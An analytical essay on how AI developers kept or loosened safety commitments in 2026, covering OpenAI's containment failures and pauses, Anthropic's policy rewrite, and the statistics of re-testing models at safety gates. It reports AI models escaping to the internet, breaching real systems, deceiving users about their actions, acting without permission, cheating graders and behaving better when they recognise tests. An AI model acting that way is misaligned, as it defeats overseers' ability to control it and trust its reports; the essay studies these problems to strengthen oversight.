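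On 20 September, a model in training found a misconfigured network service and reached the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, but this time OpenAI found out during the run. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, for 11 days according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

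OpenAI tightened its rules further after this second miss. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The work covered escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. So far, each of these misses has led to stricter standards rather than downward drift. But all of this happened within five months of the attack, and standards could still drift later, since NASA's oversight was also strict soon after Challenger.

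### Stricter practice without a new framework

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. Less than three months earlier, *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) had called it "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI said the new measures were not only a response to the attack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company described them as part of a wider tightening as models became more capable.

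No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by late November, but OpenAI published guidelines in September for *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes how the guidelines would work. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

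Including safety in performance reviews could help or do harm, depending on what the reviews reward. Managers credited for a thorough safety case have a reason to look for problems, but those credited for a period without incidents have a reason to classify fewer events as incidents. Company boards similarly protected bonuses by adjusting what counted as earnings.

The guidelines do not yet bind OpenAI the way a framework is supposed to. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or their release.

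Whereas NASA's practice became looser than its written rules, OpenAI's has become stricter. This is safer, but OpenAI could relax a requirement that exists only in its operations without editing any document whose versions outsiders can compare. OpenAI is also revising its thresholds just as its models reach them, and it could either write the stricter practice into the new text or define the Critical level so that fewer models meet it.

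Who applies the rules also matters. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed severe risks, which OpenAI denied. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that research leaders for each area of risk now report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

### Astra at the Critical level

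OpenAI had to apply its existing framework to Astra before any rewrite. That August, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. Help Net Security reports that a model meets this definition if it can, without human help, find unknown weaknesses in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. Because OpenAI could not rule this out, it applied its strictest controls before it had finished the evaluation. It also said that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

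On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The written rule had never banned the release of Critical models, so this was consistent with it, and OpenAI did not change the threshold.

OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Whether it did depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI itself judged. A stronger rule would set in advance what the safeguards had to achieve, such as how many hours they must withstand attacks by a skilled team.

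In the summer of 2026, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after finding that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause six months earlier, in version 3.0 of its safety policy, but the April revision stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. That freedom was enough in this case, though a promise would have mattered more if Anthropic had wanted to continue.

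### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer keeping its standard after a miss. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. According to Jain, it also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

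OpenAI didn't relabel these results or limit the test to milder cases. But the decision was easier than it looks, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company still had a new flagship to sell, and because an agent that misreports its own actions is a bad product. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The decision would have been harder if customers had liked the model, competitors could not match it, and its failure mostly threatened people other than its customers.

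OpenAI also lost less by holding to its standard than Dewatripont and Maskin's lender would have, because it could reject this version and still use much of the work that went into it. It hopes to use the same base model, the product of the expensive first stage of training, for further reinforcement learning and later GPT-6 models. Developers may find it easier to hold to a standard if they apply it while a failed model can still go back for more training, instead of at the end, when they can only release the model or abandon it.

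Jain compared the model with its predecessor. This prevents a new model from being worse than the last one on the same tests, and on its own it would only make the standard stricter over time. But this depends on OpenAI always comparing a new model with the best earlier one. If OpenAI instead compared it with a model released under a waiver, the exception would become the standard, as it did at NASA.

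## Whether to drop a commitment that cannot be met

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had another new model to sell and could keep training the one that failed. In February 2026, Anthropic expected a harder problem, because its policy called for safeguards that it did not think it could build in time for future models, and the alternative was to stop. Version 3.0 of the policy is not strictly a reset, because Anthropic expected to miss the standard and loosened it before having to apply it to any model.

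### What the old policy required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. Unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It would then add the safeguards, or interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

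Anthropic spelled out these steps only for ASL-3. More capable models would need ASL-4, which included protection against theft by states but which Anthropic had not yet defined in detail. The duty to pause at that level came from a general promise at the start of the document not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
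|---|---|---|
| A model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| A model could help expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4 expected | ASL-3 safeguards on more kinds of use; stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| A model could greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | A list of safety projects; stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
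| The stronger safeguards are not ready | Pause, by implication | Publish the risk and explain the decision; delay only in two situations |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. It also introduced *Risk Reports* and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The reports, due every three to six months, cover all released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In them, Anthropic must say how much risk remains after its safeguards and why the benefits justify it. The roadmap lists public goals, most with dates, that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure.

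Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, but Anthropic can't yet match them. The second condition is hard to meet. If Anthropic were 80% sure about each of four competitors, and the four were independent, it would be only 41% sure about all of them.

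Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a great deal because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

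### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, he makes an argument with four premises:

1. Anthropic could not protect its models against state-backed attackers in time, except by halting development or slowing it drastically.
2. A halt by Anthropic alone would do little good.
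3. The prospect of a halt put staff under pressure to find that models had not crossed the thresholds.
4. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy.

He concludes that the company should drop the implied promise to pause, describe its risks openly and set goals that it can reach.

### Whether the safeguards were out of reach

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Anthropic supports its case with a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest security level in the report, SL5, as "currently not possible". But Anthropic moved SL4, the level below, into its industry recommendations. The quotation about SL5 is relevant mainly because Anthropic had said that its highest threshold for AI research might need more than ASL-4.

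In May 2025, Anthropic still described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky had started pushing for the rewrite three months earlier. He says that even when he first promoted these policies, he doubted that a company could protect its weights from states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He still thought it was worth agreeing that such protection was desirable and working out the rest later. So at least one of the people behind the idea knew that this part might fail, but people who read Anthropic's description had no way of knowing that.

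A more basic objection is that Anthropic could always have kept its promise, because under an if-then commitment a company that can't build the safeguards can still stop. But Anthropic could not have kept the promise and also kept up with its competitors, so the argument depends on whether stopping would have been worthwhile.

### Whether one company's pause would help

Karnofsky thinks some competitors close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet show that it is high. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it could not make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in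 the grey zone would be asking others to act on a danger it could not demonstrate, and Karnofsky expects they would dismiss the company as alarmist.

Williams and Freund reply that a pause would be a credible sign that the company took the risk seriously and might push others to act, while a report that found unacceptable risk but defended the release would not get the same reaction. They also argue that if the problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic (2026) has since done more by adding a goal, in October 2026, to publish by January 2027 policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it had decided not to.

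Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances. He objects to promising one because he doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance. He has described some of them in a private document. Publishing it would not bind Anthropic, but if those circumstances arose, outsiders could ask why the company had not paused.

The pauses of summer 2026 are only partial evidence against Karnofsky. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training, which shows that a company can pause without waiting for everyone else. But those pauses lasted weeks and came after the companies' models had broken into real systems. Karnofsky was considering pauses that might last years, over dangers that had not yet appeared.

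### Pressure on the people who assess models

Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, so his account is evidence of pressure but not of a wrong assessment. Although he wanted the policy changed, his account is still plausible, given that NASA's managers avoided classifying the foam loss in a way that could have delayed the next launch.

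A stricter commitment can make a company less likely to declare that a model has crossed a safety threshold, even if nobody lies. Suppose, as an invented example, that failing to declare a real crossing would cost the company $100 million. If declaring a crossing costs $5 million in extra safeguards, it is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is above 5%. If declaring one also halts training and costs a total of $50 million, the chance must be above 50%. At a 30% chance, the company would declare a crossing under the milder rule but not under the stricter one.

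But a declaration under the mild rule prevents less harm. Suppose a halt would prevent all of the harm and the extra safeguards would prevent a fifth of it. When the chance of a crossing is 30%, the mild rule prevents more harm, because the strict rule leads to no declaration. When the chance is 60%, the strict rule also leads to a declaration and prevents five times as much harm as the mild rule. The argument for removing the consequence is therefore strongest if the evidence stays uncertain for a long time, as Karnofsky expects, and much weaker if clear evidence arrives before the harm does.

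Anthropic's later conduct fits his prediction. Under the old policy, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold, but by November, under the new policy, it had declared that a more demanding threshold had been met. The lighter consequence of meeting the threshold under the new policy may have made this easier to admit, but Anthropic had also had nine months to improve its models.

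Anthropic could have reduced the pressure without removing the consequence, by giving the assessment to outsiders who gain nothing from a release. Karnofsky says that outside review is still experimental and that suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find. This is a reason to be careful about relying on outside reviewers, but it applies equally to the outside reviews of Risk Reports that Anthropic hopes to make routine.

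### Promises that people had relied on

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, sees the rewrite as a broken promise, even though the policy's text always allowed revisions. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that people who expected Anthropic to revise it were often dismissed or insulted.

Anthropic's public statements support part of this. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's safety measures as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. It was natural for readers to take this to mean that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors didn't.

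Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He would have wanted a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat revisions as dishonourable. He also says that changing the policy took a year of effort, so Anthropic could not rewrite it whenever it liked. This answers the charge that the policy placed no limits on the company, but it doesn't help people who joined Anthropic, or defended it, because of the promise. Anthropic could have a right to revise the promise and still have a duty to those people.

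The loss of trust may also weaken the Roadmap, which Anthropic put in the promise's place. If the company misses a Roadmap goal, it faces embarrassment instead of a pause. That embarrassment puts pressure on the company only if people expect it to keep its word, and Williams and Freund report that some people now have less confidence that it will.

They are more worried that other developers will copy the looser commitments without the new reports. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he doesn't believe any leading developer would pause significantly because of such a policy. He also expects outsiders to compare the companies' reports, which would put pressure on companies with weaker ones. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty four months after version 3.0, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's example influenced that decision.

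Overall, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. They prefer dropping the pledge openly and adding other measures to either pausing or keeping the pledge but using an exception to avoid it. This is partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

### The exception Anthropic did not use

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that these policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe but that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Even when such policies were new, METR proposed an escape clause in case cautious developers slowed down while others rushed ahead. A developer could sometimes continue scaling if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees,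 its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Anthropic wrote its own version of the clause and later widened it. According to Williams and Freund, the first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government, but it did not have to exhaust the alternatives first.

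Using METR's clause would have been more like a waiver than a rewrite, and Anthropic would have had to justify each departure from its standard. But Anthropic could not properly have used even its own version of the clause in February 2026, because it said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

The realistic alternative was to wait, which Karnofsky does not think would obviously have been wrong, though he gives several reasons against it. Staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, one to do whatever would make risks very low and another to do what was achievable. Using the clause later would have meant raising an alarm that the evidence might not support. If nobody had reacted, other developers would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

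Karnofsky could also argue that it was better to change the policy early, when no finished model was waiting for release, because Anthropic was then not changing it to get a particular product out. Some of the disclosure METR proposed also remains. Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers already create, it must describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and both its board and its trust must approve the report. But Anthropic no longer has a strict standard of its own to which going ahead on these grounds would be an exception.

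### Goals that are ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky proposes that public goals work best when they are hard but within reach. His main evidence is Anthropic's work against *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Robust defences needed good classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. Teams across the company also had to build these classifiers into products, handle false alarms, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get partners to run the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without its policy.

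The security goals worked less well. Some employees thought ASL-3 required that even a skilled colleague with authorised access be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover theft by such colleagues, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that version without some of the controls it worked hardest on. The focus on model weights may also have drawn effort away from many small improvements in ordinary security. ASL-4 seemed so remote that Anthropic could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve gradually and hope the deadline would not come soon.

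This last case resembles a share option when the share price has fallen so far below the option's fixed price that the executive has stopped trying. A nearer goal may well get more work done. But the jailbreak defences are weak evidence that goals work without firm consequences, because Anthropic built them under the old policy, which it says it wanted to make important safeguards "requirements for launching (and training) new models". Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that leadership supported a public goal. His examples don't show whether the public goal or the launch requirement mattered more, because the jailbreak work had both.

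An achievable goal, like a sales target, reflects what people can get done rather than how much risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 still sets out what acceptable risk would require, but mostly as recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

### What happened to the first Roadmap goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording and dates of goals the company has completed or changed, so outsiders can check what became of them.

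| Goal | Target date when first set | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; Anthropic chose two |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then broadly met |
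| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic considered it met as of 8 July; two new goals replaced it |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that matches its public bounty programme | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Checks that Claude follows its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly unmet |

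Three more goals, on security, attack investigations and internal monitoring, are not due until 2027.

The jailbreak goal is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it and stated in advance how it would judge the result. It compared its automated system with people who had looked for jailbreaks for a reward, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the people took weeks or months. But Anthropic judged the result itself and had not yet published the longer account it promised. The two goals due on 1 April are weaker evidence because they required only choosing projects and writing a report.

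Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This covers only one reason for lowering a goal, and a company can nearly always give another. For example, a company that lacks the staff to finish a project can say that it needed them for something more important, and both explanations may be true.

The postponed security project shows how hard the promise is to apply. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months, although it had originally allowed only six weeks for the work. It said it was moving people to a broader security goal that would do more good, and had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. These reasons concern priorities and evidence rather than inability. Anthropic also kept the project and broadly completed it by the new date, though it did little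 of the planned work on physical security. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the broader goal benefited, because it is due in July 2027 and Anthropic has withheld some of the details. In October, Anthropic tightened that goal modestly by adding two areas, but did not report its progress.

The retired goal on Claude's constitution had already changed once. At first, Anthropic promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it clarified that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the changed version. If it revised the text in January and deployed a model trained on it in June, the deadline would move from April to about the end of August. The later start is defensible, since an unused draft affects nobody, but it also gives Anthropic more time.

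When Anthropic retired the goal, it reported that it had met several parts of it, including the use of methods that examine a model's internal workings, but had done less than it intended to test its own arguments that its models are aligned. In February it had already said that its tests so far were too limited to count as thorough. It did not give this shortfall as the reason for retiring the goal. No entry in Anthropic's log up to October describes a goal as missed.

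The retirement has also left the Roadmap without a dated goal for alignment since October, although Version 3.0 says the Roadmap will contain concrete plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will at least keep the public constitution up to date. On the same page, it still lists systematic alignment audits among the work it expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could happen as early as 2027. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals it failed to meet, so in the next one it will have to say whether the retirement was a change, a failure or both.

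## Testing a model again after it fails a gate

A developer can weaken a safety gate by testing the same model until it passes. This leaves the policy's text unchanged, so outsiders can't detect it by comparing versions, as they usually can when a developer rewrites a policy. Investors complained about share plans that similarly re-tested missed pay conditions, but the effect is easier to calculate for a safety gate.

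### Ten tries at the 2% gate

In the invented example, the gate allows at most 20 unauthorised actions in an audit of 1,000 tasks. Suppose the model's true rate is 3%, so it ought to fail. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it passes one audit anyway is the chance of 20 or fewer unauthorised actions. With C(1000, k) for the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 1,000, this is

the sum over k = 0 to 20 of C(1000, k) × 0.03^k × 0.97^(1000 − k) = 3.33%.

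If the developer runs ten re-tests on new tasks each time, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.0333)^10 = 28.7%.

The developer would have to raise the limit from 20 to 26 or 27 to give this model the same chance of passing in a single audit. The ten re-tests therefore loosen the gate by about a third, although the documented limit is still 2%.

The table compares this model with a better one, whose true rate is 1.5% and which ought to pass.

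| Audits allowed | 3% model passes at least once | 1.5% model passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 15.6% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 28.7% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 49.2% | over 99.9% |

Most good models that fail the first audit through bad luck pass a second one. Almost all the benefit of further audits goes to bad models.

### What the developer did between the tests

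These figures apply to an unchanged model. A second audit of that model adds to the evidence from the first, so the developer should count both results. If the developer repeats the audit until the model passes and reports only the pass, readers can't see that the model may have passed by chance.

If the developer has repaired the model, the old result applies only to the earlier version, and a new audit is the right way to find out whether the repair worked. Suppose the agent kept using passwords because one of its tools displayed them, and the team removes them from the tool. The developer can also predict which failures should disappear. If other kinds disappear instead, luck probably contributed to the pass.

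OpenAI did something like this in 2026 with an internal model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to the company's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the behavior it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. It also kept monitoring the model, which matters because tests built from known failures may miss new ones.

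A repeat test is hardest to interpret when the developer has trained the model on the tasks it failed. Suppose the team trains the agent on the 31 flagged tasks until it handles all of them properly, then runs the same 1,000 tasks again. The agent will take no unauthorised actions on those tasks whether it has learned a general lesson about permissions or only the 31 answers. Only the general lesson will help it on new tasks, so an agent that has learned just the answers will still take about 30 unauthorised actions in the next 1,000.

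Training a model on the tasks it failed can still be a good way to repair it, but it is a mistake to use the same tasks afterwards as evidence that the repair worked.

### How a test wears out

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem with *holdout data*, examples they keep out of training so they can test the finished model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this test works because the model is independent of the holdout data. Once researchers use the result to choose their next version, later versions are no longer independent and may fit the quirks of the holdout data. A familiar example is trying many versions and reporting the best. Researchers can easily correct for this if they fixed the list of versions beforehand, but the correction is much harder if each version depends on earlier results.

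The more a developer learns from a test's results, the faster the test becomes unreliable with reuse. Dwork and colleagues show that after a developer has received k bits of information from a test, the chance of a misleading result can grow by a factor of up to 2^k, because the developer could have learned at most 2^k different things.

Suppose the developer hears only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. If it reaches a tenth re-test, every earlier result was a fail, so it could have planned all ten versions in advance. If every version has a true rate of 3%, the chance that any of them passes is at most 10 × 3.33%, or about 33%, even if every re-test uses the same 1,000 tasks.

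If the developer also sees which 31 tasks the agent failed, the guarantee becomes worthless, because there are nearly 10^59 possible lists of 31 tasks out of 1,000, or about 196 bits of information. The next version may still be a real improvement, but there is no longer any mathematical reason to trust its score on those 1,000 tasks. The list is the feedback engineers most need to fix the agent, but it also does the most damage to the test.

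### What training against tests has done

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 reasoning model to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Across a range of tests, the rate at which it withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the model might have become better at recognising tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports the researchers' finding that recognising a test reduced scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

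*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) studies models' reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. In one scenario, which tempts a model to falsify a log, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of cases late in its capabilities training but in only 0.7% by the time of release. The share of cases in which it wrote reasoning about graders or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write such reasoning down, and it would pass a gate based on that scenario in either case.

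After later training, however, o3's rate of misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in another scenario, where a high test score would block the model's deployment. So the model had not simply learned to produce whatever its testers wanted.

They also describe how such a problem could build up. Developers catch misbehaviour in real use, turn it into an evaluation, and then work to improve the score. If a model misbehaves only when nobody is watching, developers never collect those cases. Repeated rounds of this process could then remove only the misbehaviour that monitors catch.

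A better check uses tasks and graders that were not used in training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes testing each trained model on 72 tasks kept out of training and scoring the results with a different AI model from the one that graded the training data. This guards against a model that has memorised tasks or learned one grader's quirks. It protects less well against a model that recognises the general style of the tests, because the 72 tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks.

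### When models recognise a test

Models can come to recognize safety tests more often even without training on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that during capabilities training with no alignment tasks, the share of cases in which o3 identified alignment evaluations in its written reasoning rose from 2% early on to 20.6% later. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports similar findings for two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

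On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discussed how models' ability to recognise tests affects its evaluations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises the main points. Each generation of models recognises tests more easily, from cues such as synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools, or obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. A new model can therefore recognise a test that its predecessor did not, and a gate could weaken from one model to the next even if the developer never reused a task or changed the limit.

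Reading a model's reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. The speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* asks how far to trust the other 80% of results when a model shows awareness in 20%.

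A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a gate if it changes the model's behaviour. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

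Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of attempts across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it took shortcuts on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and it sometimes misdescribed its own solutions. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively thinks that the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding recognisable traps. If so, a gate made of such traps would rank the two models wrongly. The experiment doesn't show how Fable 5.2 came to behave this way.

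Anthropic's figures don't show how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the company found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally recognised a test and acted on that recognition in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* gives a partial answer for that model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, misbehaviour sometimes increased, but the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

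Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task.

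Telling the models what the evaluation measured raised their scores significantly, and a false description lowered them. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. The test situations only approximately matched real ones, but if training taught a model nothing except what this test was for, its score on a re-test might rise from the overall 46.1% towards 61%, while its behaviour in real use stayed the same.

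### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to count every attempt and publish the count. A reader who knows that a model passed on its eleventh audit can do the arithmetic above. The developer has to define an attempt beforehand so that it can't later call failures practice runs. Publishing the count also embarrasses a company that tests a lot, and it doesn't show whether the model trained on the test. Outside assessors could check that. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give Apollo Research evaluation results, relevant training data and records of interventions during training. Apollo will publish two reports, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

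Another remedy is to pool the results. After 31 unauthorised actions in the first 1,000 tasks, the model would need 9 or fewer in the next 1,000 to keep the total to 40 in 2,000. An unchanged model with a true rate of 3% would manage this about once in 180,000 tries. But pooling unfairly counts a repaired model's old failures against it. Even if the repair had cut the true rate to 1.5%, the model would have only a 7% chance of passing. Pooling therefore gives developers a reason to present any small adjustment as a repair, so that the old failures are excluded.

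If the limit gets stricter after each failure, no one has to decide what counts as a repair. Suppose each re-test uses 1,000 new tasks and the limit falls by one task each time, from 20 in the original audit to 19 in the first re-test and 18 in the second.

| Re-test | Limit | 3% model passes | Model repaired to 1.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2.0% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 18 | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 17 | 0.7% | 75.0% |
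| 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.002% | 11.7% |

The chance that the 3% model passes at least one of the ten re-tests falls from 28.7% to 4.5%. It stays below 5% however many re-tests the developer runs, because each re-test under a new limit adds so little to the chance.

If a developer finds the right repair on its first attempt, its chance of passing the first re-test falls only from 91.9% to 87.7%. But if it needs five attempts, its good model's chance of passing is not much better than 50%.

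A larger audit would help more than any rule about repeats. With 3,000 tasks and a limit of 60 (still 2%), the 3% model passes only about once in 2,300 audits, and the 1.5% model fails only 1.3% of the time. This audit costs three times as much, and the developer has to fix the number of tasks in advance, because adding tasks only when the count looks bad is a form of re-testing.

The last remedy is a sealed set of tasks, which the team never sees and the developer uses only for the final decision. The team can then train on its practice tests as much as it likes, but a sealed set is expensive to build and loses some of its value each time the developer uses it. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, slows this loss by comparing the result on the open data with the result on the sealed data. If the two are close, it reports only that. If they differ, it returns a figure with random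 noise added. The developer can then query the sealed data a very large number of times, as long as it doesn't overfit too often. The proof assumes that the sealed examples come from the same source as the situations of interest, so it offers no protection if models recognise the sealed tasks as a test.

Tests built from real use reduce that problem. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, researchers take anonymised conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that a model recognised standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time when asked. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed clearly between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for standard tests. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their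 predictions before they could see any data from real use.

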